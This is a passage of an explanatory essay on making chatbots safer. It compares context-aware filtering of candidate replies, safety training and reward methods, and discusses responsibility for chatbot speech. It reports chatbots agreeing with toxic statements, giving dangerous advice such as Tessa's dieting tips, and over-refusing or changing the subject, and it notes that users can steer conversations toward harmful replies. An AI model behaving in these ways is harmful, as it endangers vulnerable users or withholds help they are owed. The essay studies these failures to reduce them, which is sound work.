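An operator can reduce exposure quickly by reviewing the most frequently sent sentences first. If 100,000 sentences accounted for 90% of all replies, one person could read them in about 140 hours. The operator would still miss harmful sentences that the chatbot rarely selects.

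### One sentence in two conversations

A filter on the reply bank would miss some harmful replies even if it judged every sentence correctly. "You should do it" is a friendly answer to someone thinking of spending two weeks in Portugal, but it could contribute to a death if sent to someone who has just written that they are thinking of ending their life. No score for the sentence alone can be right in both conversations. Deleting the sentence would prevent the harmful reply, but the developers would then have to delete "Yes", "Good idea" and "I agree" for the same reason.

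A report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, describes screenshots in which the chatbot Iruda, asked about lesbians, answered that "they give me the creeps, and it's repulsive". If this reply came unchanged from the reply bank, the woman who wrote it may have been talking about something else, such as spiders.

A conversation-time filter therefore scores the pair. Let u(x, y) be the estimated probability that the reply y would be harmful in the context x, and τ the limit that the operator sets. When a message arrives, the system goes through these steps:

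1. Check the message for an emergency, and send a prepared reply at once if there is one.
2. Otherwise, retrieve a shortlist of candidates from the bank.
3. Compute u(x, y) for each candidate and remove those that score τ or more.
4. Send whichever remaining candidate fits the context best.
5. If none remains, send a prepared reply.

As with a joint encoder's score, the system has to compute u(x, y) during the conversation, so it does this only for the shortlist.

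The next table shows why the third step needs the context. The scores are invented, and the limit τ is 0.2.

| Candidate | Score for the sentence alone | After the holiday plan | After the statement about suicide |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You should do it." | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| "That sounds lovely." | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| "You deserve a break." | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.60 |

A bank filter would keep all three sentences. If the message is the holiday plan, the conversation-time filter also passes all three, and the system sends the best match. If the message is the statement about suicide and the first step has failed to recognise it as an emergency, the third step rejects every candidate and the system uses a prepared reply.

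The fallback reply has to suit the reason the candidates failed. Dinan and colleagues report that a chatbot which changed the subject in unsafe situations still kept people engaged. Changing the subject may be a reasonable way to deal with an insult, but it would be cruel to someone in despair. A stock reply like XiaoIce's, which asks what the user thinks, would be worse. For emergencies like this, the operator needs a separate reply that takes the user's statement seriously and explains how to reach a crisis line or the emergency services.

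### Early tests of harm in context

Dinan and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a chatbot can do harm. It can start the harm itself, as Microsoft's Tay did when it posted racist abuse on Twitter in 2016. It can agree with something harmful that the user has said. Or it can pose as an expert and give unsafe advice.

Filtering the bank of candidate replies works best for catching abuse, because harmful agreement and advice can sound harmless out of context. In one study, a participant told the voice assistant Siri about taking OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, and asked how many drinks would be all right that night. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m. The participant concluded that it was fine to drink until then, a mistake that could have been fatal.

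Dinan and colleagues tested whether five chatbots and language models would agree with 510 statements such as "Women are unintelligent". At least 43% of each system's replies were positive in tone, but this is a crude measure of agreement because most replies also contained a negation and some may have been polite disagreement. *Recent Advances towards Safe, Responsible, and Moral Dialogue Systems* (Deng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a more direct result from another study, in which chatbots were three times as likely to agree with toxic messages as with safe ones.

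*On the Safety of Conversational Models* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a dataset called DiaSafety to test whether a classifier could detect replies that are harmful only in context. It contains about 11,500 pairs of a message and a reply, mostly from Reddit, though chatbots generated some of the replies. People first discarded any reply that was harmful when read without its message. People or programs then labelled 5,181 of the remaining pairs as unsafe and 6,311 as safe.

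Detoxify, a classifier for toxic language, caught only 5.3% of the unsafe replies when it received the reply alone. This was almost inevitable, because the researchers had already used Detoxify to remove replies it classified as toxic. When it also received the message being answered, it caught 58.5% of the unsafe replies but wrongly flagged about 40% of the safe ones, which is not much better than guessing. Classifiers that the researchers trained on DiaSafety caught 85.8% of the unsafe replies and wrongly flagged about 14% of the safe ones.

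The researchers also trained classifiers without the messages. These had an average F1 score of 70.6 out of 100, compared with 84.0 for classifiers that had the messages. The F1 score falls when a classifier misses unsafe replies or flags safe ones. The difference was large for replies that insulted the user (63.0 against 85.2) but small for unqualified medical advice (90.9 against 94.5), probably because a classifier can recognise such advice from words about drugs and treatment.

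Sun and colleagues recommend checking a reply on its own first, then together with the message it answers, with a separate classifier for each check. Detoxify had already learned from single sentences when they trained it on their message-reply pairs, but it still did worse than their own classifiers, which had no such earlier training. Developers of a retrieval chatbot can run the first check in advance, when they clean its bank of replies.

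Each context in DiaSafety is a single message, so the dataset can't be used to test whether a classifier detects harm that builds up over a conversation. The people who labelled the pairs also often disagreed about whether a reply ignored a risk to the user's health, so some of those labels are doubtful.

### Classifiers that read the conversation

Several moderation systems now take earlier messages into account. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) gives Meta's Llama Guard as an example.

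Checking only the user's message would be simpler but would block many good replies. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) examines 41,944 pairs of prompts and replies from seven small open models. At least 93% of the replies to malicious prompts were safe, presumably often because the model refused. The study rates classifiers on a scale where 1 means every harmful pair ranks above every safe one. The best classifier scored 0.885 when it received the reply, while those that received only the prompt scored between 0.05 and 0.51.

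Including the user's message can also cause a classifier to make errors. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safety classifiers in Southeast Asian languages, reports that harmful prompts made a leading classifier more likely to flag the reply, whether or not the reply was harmful. The classifier underestimated the danger of harmful replies to harmless prompts. A filter with the first fault might reject a kind, sensible reply to a user in crisis because the user's message was alarming.

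Longer conversations are harder still. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users who pressured an AI companion, such as a friend or romantic partner. Across ten models in the companion's role, unsafe behaviour appeared in 9.8% of conversations with one reply and 28.1% of those with seven. In 84% of the seven-reply conversations that contained unsafe behaviour, it began after the first reply.

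Liao and colleagues then trained a classifier, CompanionGuard, to judge whether a companion's latest reply is unsafe in the context of the conversation. On 857 test replies (528 of them unsafe), it was right 73.5% of the time. gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, an open classifier from OpenAI, was right 59.6% of the time using the same rules. Labeling every reply unsafe would have been right 61.6% of the time. The error rates below follow from their reported accuracy and F1 scores, and include those of GPT-5.6 Luna, a general-purpose model.

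| Classifier | Unsafe replies caught | Safe replies wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CompanionGuard | 74% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 46% | 19% |

These rates are probably worse than they would be in everyday use. Each safe example ends with the companion's last reply before its first failure, when the conversation may already have been going wrong. Another language model supplied the labels, so some apparent mistakes may be labeling errors.

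Still, none of the three would come close to the 99% filter in these conversations. A system that produces only one reply and checks it with CompanionGuard would reject about a quarter of safe replies. A system with several candidates could often send another one instead.

### When the candidates are new each time

Generative models can produce several candidates too. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, describe a Google dialogue model that wrote a set of possible replies to each message. It estimated how safe each one was in its context and removed those below a threshold. It then ranked the rest by

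3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

and sent the highest. The same model wrote and judged the replies, so judging a candidate required processing only a few extra tokens. It had learned to judge safety from crowdworkers' ratings of replies in about 8,000 conversations, some of which touched on sensitive topics or deliberately tried to provoke it.

LaMDA generated its candidate replies only after a user wrote something, so nobody could inspect them beforehand. Rejecting a candidate also doesn't change the model, which is just as likely to write the same sentence the next time it gets the same context, so the filter has to catch it again.

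In a reply bank, filtering leaves a fixed set of harmful sentences. With a generative model, the danger depends on what share of its candidates are harmful in the current context. Call this share h, and suppose again that the filter misses 1% of harmful candidates and wrongly rejects 1% of good ones. Then the harmful share of the candidates that pass is

0.01h / [0.01h + 0.99(1 − h)]

If 0.1% of candidates are harmful, about one in 99,000 of those that pass the filter is harmful, the same proportion as in the filtered bank. If a user has steered the conversation so far that half the candidates are harmful, one in 100 of those that pass is harmful. If 95% are harmful, about one in six of those that pass is harmful.

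This affects what the system should do when every candidate fails. A generative system can write more candidates, unlike a retrieval chatbot with a small bank. Before its safety training, LaMDA sampled 16 candidates at a time. If 95% of candidates were harmful, all 16 would be harmful about 44% of the time. If the system kept sampling until a candidate passed, the reply it sent would have about a one-in-six chance of being harmful. Sending a prepared reply after one failed batch is therefore safer.

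A filter can also start checking a generated reply before the model has finished writing it. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, classifiers that had read about a third of a reply reached roughly 85 to 95% of their full-text score. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a classifier that checks each token as it appears and is only slightly less accurate than a version that reads the complete reply. But users who see the text as the model writes it may read something harmful before the classifier reacts.

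Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that large models such as LaMDA can still produce a long tail of rare inappropriate replies. A filter can stop some of these from reaching users, but it does not make the model write them less often. To do that, developers have to change what the model tends to write.

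## Training generative models away from harmful replies

Developers can make a generative model less likely to write harmful replies by removing harmful material from its training text, training it further on better replies (fine-tuning), or rewarding it for replies that people prefer.

None of these makes a harmful reply impossible. At each step, the model gives every token t in its vocabulary a score z_t and turns the scores into probabilities:

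p(t) = exp(z_t) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Training changes the scores, but exp(z) is above zero for any finite score z, so every string of words keeps some probability. A harmful reply of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a chance of about one in a million. If training halves the probability of each token, the chance falls to about one in a trillion, but only for that wording in that context. An operator can also stop the model from picking very improbable tokens, which rules out some replies to a given message. However, another message may make the same tokens probable.

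### Removing material before training

If developers remove an insult from the training text, training won't make that sequence of words more probable. Removal doesn't teach the model to avoid the insult, though, so the model may still put it together from ordinary words it learned elsewhere.

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, tried two ways of cleaning a collection of Reddit comments. The first dropped every example in which a safety classifier flagged the message or the reply, which left 70% of the data. The second dropped everything by any author whose comments the classifier flagged more than 12% of the time, which left 30%. They then trained small models on each version and had them reply to messages from Reddit. A classifier flagged 15.9% of the replies from a model trained on all the data, 11.1% from one trained without the flagged authors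 and 5.8% from one trained without the flagged examples. Removing authors worked less well even though it discarded far more data, apparently because many people who are usually civil sometimes write something offensive.

A model trained on text without abuse has no good example of how to answer it. Xu and colleagues point out that their models often copied words from the user's message, so a model trained on clean text could still repeat an insult the user had just typed.

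Removal can work better when the harm depends on specialised knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the data before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, and the filtering did not make them noticeably worse at unrelated tasks. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in their input, so an operator who adds retrieval to such a model could reintroduce the information its developers removed.

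The Chinese company Moonshot had less success removing hacking skills from its model. In October 2026 it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. To limit misuse, Moonshot had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released version solved 81% of the tasks in the company's hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without these cuts and 33.3% for the model's predecessor, Kimi K3.

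In the hard tasks that Maier (2026) describes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model received a program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Removing the data doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But without the removal, the new training would have raised the score by 57.2 points over K3, so the removal prevented only about a sixth of that gain (9.5 points).

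The timing of the removal may explain part of the difference from *Deep Ignorance*. Kimi's announcement describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with further training, and Maier reports that Moonshot removed the material from the later stages. Whatever K3 had already learned about hacking presumably remained. The kind of harm also matters, because finding a software flaw to exploit it takes much the same skill as finding it to fix it. Moonshot kept its general coding tasks, and developers can't remove that skill without making the model worse at programming.

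Moonshot said it did not want the release to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). That modest aim is compatible with releasing a very capable model. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model on simulated computer networks. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that on three of them the model did about as well as one that Anthropic had released in June, although neither completed the hardest network.

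### Fine-tuning on better replies

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters to make chosen replies more probable. For each context x, developers supply a good reply y*, and training increases log p(y* | x). The probabilities of all possible replies add up to one, so the combined probability of the others must fall. Suppose a good reply has a probability of 20% and harmful replies have 5% between them. If training raises the good reply to 60% and the rest shrink in proportion, the harmful ones fall to 2.5%. But the training example doesn't identify any reply as harmful. The probability of harmful replies falls only because that of the good reply rises, and in a very different context it may not fall at all.

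Xu and colleagues found that polite training examples can improve a chatbot's replies in similar conversations without improving its replies to provocation. They compared a model trained only on Reddit with the same model after fine-tuning on polite conversations between crowdworkers. In conversations like the crowdworkers', a classifier flagged 8.1% of the Reddit model's replies and 1.8% of the fine-tuned model's. When people had deliberately provoked the chatbot, human judges found 57.2% of the Reddit model's replies acceptable and 55.0% of the fine-tuned model's.

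Developers therefore also need examples of good replies to unpleasant or dangerous messages. Paying people to write these is slow and expensive, so Ajayi, Negi and colleagues (2024), in *Using Information Retrieval Techniques to Automatically Repurpose Existing Dialogue Datasets*, looked for them in DiaSafety, Sun and colleagues' collection of safe and unsafe message-reply pairs. A classifier picked out the unsafe pairs. For each one, the system used the message to search the collection's safe replies and replaced the unsafe reply with the best match. The researchers then fine-tuned a small generative model on the revised pairs, in effect using a retrieval chatbot to supply its training examples.

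Three raters each judged 50 pairs from the original collection and from two revised versions.

| Version of the data | Unsafe replies (of 50) | Relevant replies (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 to 16 | 45 to 49 |
| Revised by keyword search | 5 to 6 | 35 to 39 |
| Revised by search for similar meaning | 6 to 7 | 43 to 47 |

Both searches removed more than half of the unsafe replies, but the keyword search often returned irrelevant replies. One parent wrote of having "four kids full time" because the other parent had been removed for abuse. The keyword search returned a sentence about owning two pairs of shoes and a full face mask, because both texts contained the word "full".

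The revisions also affected what the models wrote. In one test message, the writer said they were 22 and wanted to die, and asked whether anyone else felt the same. The model fine-tuned on the original data replied, "I think of that all the time." After the revision by meaning, the reply was "i'm sorry to hear that. i hope you feel better soon." This is kinder, but it still doesn't direct the person to help, and the model can't learn a better answer from the examples than the best one in the pool.

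Some unsafe replies also remained in the revised data, many of them medical advice. The classifier that sorted the pairs was right only about three-quarters of the time, and its mistakes became examples for the model to imitate.

### Rewarding preferred replies

In reward training, the model learns from its own replies. It writes two or more replies to the same message, and people choose the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns from these choices to give each reply a score r(x, y), so that the chance that people prefer reply a to reply b is

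1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, a) − r(x, b)]))

The developers then train the chatbot to write replies that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. This training directly lowers the probability of bad replies, because the model generates them and receives low scores. Developers often fine-tune the chatbot before this step. Ajayi and colleagues describe how Touvron and colleagues (2023) had annotators write messages meant to provoke unsafe replies, along with safe and helpful answers, and also used reward training.

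If the training works perfectly, the new probability of a reply is

p_new(y | x) = p_old(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where β sets the strength of the penalty and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose good replies score 1, harmful ones score 0, and β is 0.2. Training then divides the odds of a harmful reply by exp(5), or about 148. In a context where 10% of the old model's replies were harmful, about one in 1,300 of the new model's are. But if a user finds a context in which 99% of the old model's replies would have been harmful, 40% of the new model's still are.

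The formula assumes that the reward model scores every reply correctly. If the reward model gives a harmful reply a high score, training makes that reply more likely. Real training also samples only a tiny fraction of possible conversations, so the improvement may not extend to unusual ones.

A reward can produce too many refusals as well. If people always prefer a refusal when a request looks dangerous, the model learns to judge the user's intention, which it often cannot know. Someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework may be planning a display or a bomb. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a way of training GPT-5 that judges the reply instead. The method penalises a reply according to how seriously it breaks the safety rules, and otherwise rewards helpfulness.

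Suppose the reward is a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. With invented scores, a flat refusal to the firework question might get 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, and exact instructions 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A general explanation that points to the manufacturer's guidance might get 1 × 0.6 = 0.6, so training would favour it. OpenAI found that this approach made the model safer and more helpful, particularly on requests that could serve harmless or harmful purposes. It also made the remaining failures less severe, a benefit that a count of harmful replies would not show.

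### A separate safety layer or safety in the model

Xu and colleagues made an early direct comparison between a filter and training. They made Roller and colleagues' 2.7-billion-parameter generative model safer in two ways.

The first was a safety layer, in which a separate classifier checked the user's message and the chatbot's reply. If it flagged either, the system changed the subject by asking, "Hey do you want to talk about something else?" and then suggesting one of 1,087 harmless topics.

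In the second, the researchers used the classifier only to prepare training data. Whenever it flagged a message or the reply to it, they replaced the reply with a change of subject. In one original pair, the reply to "I hate everyone. Acceptable?" was "I accept that I hate you too." They replaced it with a suggestion to talk about Party City, an American chain of party shops. After being fine-tuned on such pairs, the model had to recognise harmful content without the classifier.

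To test safety, the researchers used 180 conversations in which crowdworkers had tried to goad chatbots into saying something offensive. Each system wrote the next reply, and three people judged it. Separately, people chatted normally with the systems, and judges chose whether they would prefer each system or the original model for a long conversation.

| System | Acceptable replies after provocation | Preferred to the original model | Changed the subject in normal chat |
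|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.0% | – | – |
| Trained with classifier A | 75.6% | 46% | 0.0% |
| Trained with classifier B | 78.3% | 49% | 0.5% |
| Layer with classifier A | 87.2% | 45% | 2.6% |
| Layer with classifier B | 83.9% | 51% | 0.3% |
| Layer with classifier C | 94.4% | 47% | 0.3% |
| Layer with classifier C and a topic filter | 96.6% | 51% | 4.8% |

Classifier B had extra training data with automatic labels. Classifier C's training data also included about 5,000 conversations in which people provoked chatbots. The topic filter avoided subjects such as politics, religion and medical advice.

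None of the differences in preference was large enough to rule out chance, so neither method clearly made the chatbot less engaging. The choice of safe reply mattered more. When the researchers trained the model to give a bland apology instead of changing the subject, only 40% of judges preferred it to the original.

The layer was safer, but the highest figures exaggerate its advantage because they come from classifier C, which was trained on the same kind of conversation as the test. No generative model was trained with C. The fairest comparison is between systems that used the same classifier. The layer led by 11.6 points with classifier A and by 5.6 points with classifier B. With 180 conversations, the first difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the second could be.

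Unsurprisingly, the trained model did worse than the classifier used to train it, because fine-tuning only imperfectly reproduced the classifier's decisions and the model also had to hold a conversation. Xu and colleagues still saw reasons to train safety into a model. A separate safety layer needs extra computing power, and anyone who downloads an open model can leave the layer out.

The trained model's good result in normal chat also does not show how often it changed the subject when replying to Reddit messages. The researchers could adjust how often it trained on changes of subject. At the lowest setting, a classifier flagged 7.5% of the model's replies to Reddit messages, and the model changed the subject only 0.2% of the time. At the setting they chose for the human tests, the flagged share fell to 0.9%, but the model changed the subject 66.1% of the time. Many of the Reddit messages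 were unpleasant, so some of these changes of subject were appropriate, but the model was safer partly because it avoided engaging with what people said.

### Why training is not deletion

Unlike a reply bank, a generative model has no entry for "They give me the creeps" that an operator could delete. The parameters that make one insult probable also help produce ordinary sentences, and training changes all these parameters together.

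The nearest equivalent is to forbid certain words while the model is writing. Xu and colleagues tried this with two lists of offensive words. A classifier flagged 10.0% of the model's replies to Reddit messages without a list, and this fell only to 9.1% with one list and 7.9% with the other, because the model still wrote offensive replies using permitted words.

But an example that teaches a model not to mock one user's appearance may also make it less likely to mock another's in different words, whereas deleting an insult from a bank of replies removes only that insult. The table compares deletion and training with the checks that an operator can run during a conversation.

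| | Deleting from a reply bank | Checking each reply | Training the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty about a known sentence | Complete for that exact wording | Complete if a rule blocks the wording, but a classifier can miss it | Makes it less likely, never impossible |
| Coverage of unseen situations | A deleted sentence stays out of every conversation, but missed ones remain | Depends on how well the classifier handles new cases | Can extend to new wordings, but weakens in unfamiliar contexts |
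| Sensitivity to context | None | Good if the classifier receives the conversation | Good where the examples or rewards covered similar contexts |
| Wrongful refusals | Rarely a refusal, but a poorer choice of replies | Easy to count and adjust by changing the limit | Harder to find, and adjusting them means more training |
| Inspection by outsiders | They can read every possible reply if the operator shares the bank | They can test the classifier and check its decisions | They can test the model but can't list its replies |
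| Speed of correction | Minutes | Minutes for a rule, longer for a classifier | Usually days or more, and copies already downloaded stay the same |

Open-weight models are easier to inspect than to correct. Outsiders can run Kimi K3.1 Pro as often as they like and calculate the probability of any reply they are worried about. But Moonshot can't recall downloaded copies, and anyone who has one can train it on the missing material.

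When only the operator can examine a chatbot, outsiders usually have to rely on what users happen to notice. A user's screenshot can prove that a chatbot sent a particular reply, but not how often it sends similar ones. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 cases where people challenged an AI system, some over misleading or harmful chatbot replies. Avoiding scrutiny was one of six ways the organisations responded.

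### The case of Tessa

A chatbot called Tessa moved from expert-written replies to generated ones. Psychologists had designed it to guide users through a programme to help prevent eating disorders, using prewritten replies. In a randomised trial with 700 women at high risk, those who used it became somewhat less worried about their weight and shape than those on a waiting list. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, offered Tessa to the public.

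In May 2023, the activist Sharon Maxwell posted that NEDA's chatbot Tessa had given her dieting advice. It told her she could safely lose one to two pounds a week and recommended eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. NEDA took the chatbot offline. NPR's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI in health* (Wells, 2023) reports that Cass, the company that ran Tessa's software, had added generative AI features in an upgrade the year before. Cass's chief executive said NEDA's contract covered this, but NEDA's chief executive said the charity had not authorised it.

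While Tessa used only sentences its experts had written, it could not recommend a calorie deficit unless one of them had written that recommendation. The upgrade removed that guarantee. It also made the error harder to correct, because no single sentence was at fault, and NEDA withdrew the whole service.

General safety training might not have prevented the advice. Doctors give similar advice to many patients who want to lose weight, so the people who rate replies for a general chatbot would probably approve of it. It was dangerous because it went to users of an eating-disorder service. The reward model or classifier would have needed to account for that, even when a user didn't mention an illness.

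Tessa's upgrade was not a controlled experiment, though. Nobody has published a count of harmful replies before and after it, and Maxwell's screenshots can't provide one. The system also changed in several ways at once, apparently without the charity's knowledge. The scripted version could have done harm too, for example by congratulating a user on making progress just after they had described skipping meals.

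### Using both, and comparing them fairly

Developers usually combine training with filtering. Thoppilan and colleagues fine-tuned LaMDA to judge the safety of its own candidate replies, then removed those that scored badly. The same classifier can clean the training text, help prepare better examples and check finished replies. When users or reviewers find a harmful reply the filter missed, the operator can block it at once and include a better answer in the next round of training.

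Xu and colleagues did not include a model that combined the layer with safety training in their human tests, but their figures allow a rough estimate of how it would perform. The layer with classifier A reduced unacceptable replies from 45.0% to 12.8%, about 28% of the original number. The model trained with the same classifier gave 24.4% unacceptable replies. If the layer had caught the same proportion of those, about 7% would have remained. The true figure would probably be higher, because a model trained with classifier A tends to fail in the cases that classifier A misses. A layer built from different data should catch more of these failures.

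A fair experiment would compare four versions of one generative model: the original, one with a filter, one with safety training and one with both. The developers would use the same definition of harm, labelled examples and safe replies for each. Xu and colleagues came close to this with classifiers A and B.

The versions should also refuse harmless messages equally often. Any chatbot can avoid harmful replies by declining to answer, so the researchers should adjust each version until it wrongly refuses, say, 2% of harmless messages, and then count the harmful replies. Xu and colleagues measured how often each system changed the subject but did not make those rates equal.

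The test conversations came from attacks on a mixture of chatbots, so nobody had looked for the particular weaknesses of each version. A better test would give separate groups of people the same amount of time to provoke each version, and have judges rate the replies without knowing which version wrote them. It would also include ordinary conversations, since the version that best resists attackers may not give other users the fewest harmful replies.

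To compare a retrieval chatbot with a generative model, the researchers would use one collection of conversations as both the reply bank and the training text. The same reviewers would spend equal time making each system safer, by deleting sentences or writing better examples. The researchers would then tell both teams about the same newly discovered harmful reply and measure how long each took to stop it, how many reworded versions still got through, and how many good replies were lost.

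## Who is responsible for a sentence someone else wrote

Some harmful replies will get past any filter or training, and someone has to answer for them. The person who wrote a retrieved reply is the obvious candidate, but writing a sentence is only one of several things a speaker normally does at once.

### Three roles in one speaker

The sociologist Erving Goffman separates three roles in *Forms of Talk* (1981). The animator produces the words, the author chooses them, and the principal is the person whose position they express and who is committed to them. In ordinary conversation, one person fills all three roles. *Participation* (Goodwin and Goodwin, 2004) gives the example of a press secretary, the animator, reading out a statement. A speechwriter may be the author, and the head of state is the principal, who bears social responsibility for the statement.

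Listeners can often tell who fills each role. *Interactive Footing* (2007) analyses a story in which a woman called Ann repeats something her husband Don said. She presents the words as his and holds him accountable for them. A retrieval chatbot also repeats someone else's words, but usually doesn't tell the user.

Consider again the sentence "I've had it since I was nine. You get used to the needles."

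| Role | Original message | The same sentence, retrieved | A similar sentence, generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animator | The writer | The chatbot | The chatbot |
| Author | The writer | The writer | No particular person |
| Principal | The writer | Unclear | Unclear |

The retrieved reply has an author but no clear principal, meaning someone committed to what it says. The writer was committed to her claim to have diabetes when she made it to a friend, but she did not make it to the chatbot's user. The chatbot does not have diabetes, and perhaps nobody at the operator has read the sentence. The generated reply has neither a clear principal nor a clear author. The model's developers did not choose the words, and neither did the people whose writing the model was trained on, unless it is repeating a passage it memorised.

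The principal is clearer for some kinds of sentence than for others. Goffman notes that a principal speaks in some capacity, often on behalf of a group. If an airline's chatbot states the refund rules, users will naturally take the airline to be the principal, whether the system retrieved the sentence or generated it. But when a chatbot gives a first-person sentence about growing up with diabetes, no company is an obvious principal.

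### Control and knowledge

A person is usually responsible for an action only if they knew the particular facts surrounding it and had control over it, in the sense that they could choose freely among alternatives (Matthias, *The responsibility gap*, 2004).

The original speaker normally meets neither condition for the reuse. Someone who wrote "You should do it" to a friend planning a holiday in Portugal did not choose to send those words to a user who had written about suicide, does not know the conversation exists and could not have stopped the reply. Agreeing to an app's terms would have changed little, because the writer still could not have known which messages the sentence would answer.

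Writers remain responsible for what they originally did with their words. A man who threatened his former partner wronged her, whether or not a chatbot later repeats the threat to a stranger. But the repetition is a separate event, caused by other people's decisions.

The operator has much more control. It chose the bank, chose or accepted the ranker, and decided whether to offer the chatbot as a shop assistant or as a companion for teenagers. It can also delete a sentence or shut the service down.

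The operator knew less, since it was unaware that this sentence would go to this user. But it knew, or could easily have found out, that filters leave some harmful sentences in a large bank and that harmless ones can become dangerous in the wrong conversation. Similarly, a radio station that broadcasts listeners' voicemails without checking them is responsible for airing them, even though it doesn't know what the next one contains.

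Control can also be split between organisations. The charity said that the company running Tessa's software upgraded it without the charity's approval. If so, the company had most of the control, while users would have taken the charity to be the principal. The charity could then fairly be blamed for failing to monitor a service it offered to vulnerable people, but less for the change itself.

### Does the operator only pass words on?

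An operator might argue that it is no more responsible for these sentences than a telephone company is for its customers' calls. *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (Nickel, 2013) gives this view some support. Nickel defines a pure medium as an instrument, such as a telephone or a printed book, that transmits messages people formulated independently of it. He also counts programs that summarise a text by extracting whole sentences as media, because they pass on existing messages. A retrieval chatbot that copies a sentence unchanged seems to qualify too.

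However, a telephone caller decides whom to call and what to tell them, whereas a retrieval chatbot's ranking program selects which sentence each user receives, based on the sentence's content. The chatbot's operator can therefore hardly claim that it only carries other people's messages.

A new recipient can also change what a sentence means. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) discusses a conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her select some of her essays. When she asked how it would know which were strongest, it answered, "by reading them". The word "them" referred to her essays only because of the earlier messages. Similarly, if someone wrote "You should do it" about a holiday and a chatbot repeats the sentence in a conversation about suicide, the user reads a recommendation of suicide that nobody made.

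Nickel might not accept that this makes the chatbot an author. He describes a sign at a drive-through restaurant that shows each driver what number customer they are. The message changes with every car, but he considers the process too simple for authorship. A ranker that compares a whole conversation with millions of sentences is far more complex, and Nickel treats authorship as a matter of degree, so a retrieval chatbot probably falls somewhere between the sign and a full author. The operator's responsibility doesn't depend on exactly where it falls, since the restaurant is responsible for its sign even though the sign is not an author.

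The comparison with a carrier works better when the system shows where a sentence came from. A search engine that displays a forum comment under its writer's name lets readers judge the source. The comparison also works better for sentences from public lectures, like some in XiaoIce's bank, because the speakers had at least chosen to address strangers.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias argues that sometimes nobody, including the operator and the manufacturer, has enough control over a learning machine to be blamed fairly for what it does. He calls this the responsibility gap. In his example, a lift system adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own parameters since installation.

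Matthias's argument applies differently to the two parts of a retrieval chatbot, the reply bank and the ranker. He contrasts older AI programs, whose stored facts and rules people could inspect and correct, with neural networks, whose contents people can only infer from their behaviour. The reply bank is like the store in those older programs, while the ranker is often a neural network. The operator can therefore find out what the chatbot might send but not exactly when it will send it, whereas the operator of a generative model can find out neither.

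Matthias also argues that society cannot do without learning machines, because simpler programs can't handle tasks such as traffic control or automated medical diagnosis. Without this premise, the manufacturer could be blamed for choosing a machine it couldn't control. The premise is much weaker for chatbots. An operator that can't predict how a companion chatbot will answer people in crisis can use prepared replies for them, or not offer the service. If it chooses a riskier design, it is responsible for taking that risk, even if nobody could have foreseen the particular reply.

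Nickel proposes assigning responsibility in advance. He compares a speaking machine to an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy flour. She works out the details in the shop, but he answers for the purchase. In what Nickel calls proxy speech, a machine supplies the words, and law or convention makes a person or company responsible for them. Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, similarly propose that artificial speakers act as proxies for the people who created them. Nickel warns that companies may try to escape this responsibility. An airline whose system sold tickets at outdated prices might claim that the sales did not reflect its intentions and so were not binding.

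In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* (2025), Löhr objects that a company can't take over all the obligations that arise in conversation. If a woman tells a friend that the bank is open on Sunday, she owes the truth to that friend in particular. Löhr accepts that Amazon is responsible when its assistant Alexa takes an order for chocolate and socks arrive instead. But he thinks it would be inappropriate to hold Amazon or anyone else responsible if a future Alexa, still learning about its owner, wrongly told him that the sun was shining. He concludes that people must either broaden their idea of responsibility to include some chatbots, which he prefers, or deny that these chatbots really speak.

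Löhr's example is persuasive partly because so little is at stake. If Alexa told its owner that a medicine was safe with alcohol, few people would accept the excuse that the device was still learning. Holding the chatbot responsible would also achieve little, because it can produce an apology but can't compensate anyone.

### Whether chatbots assert anything

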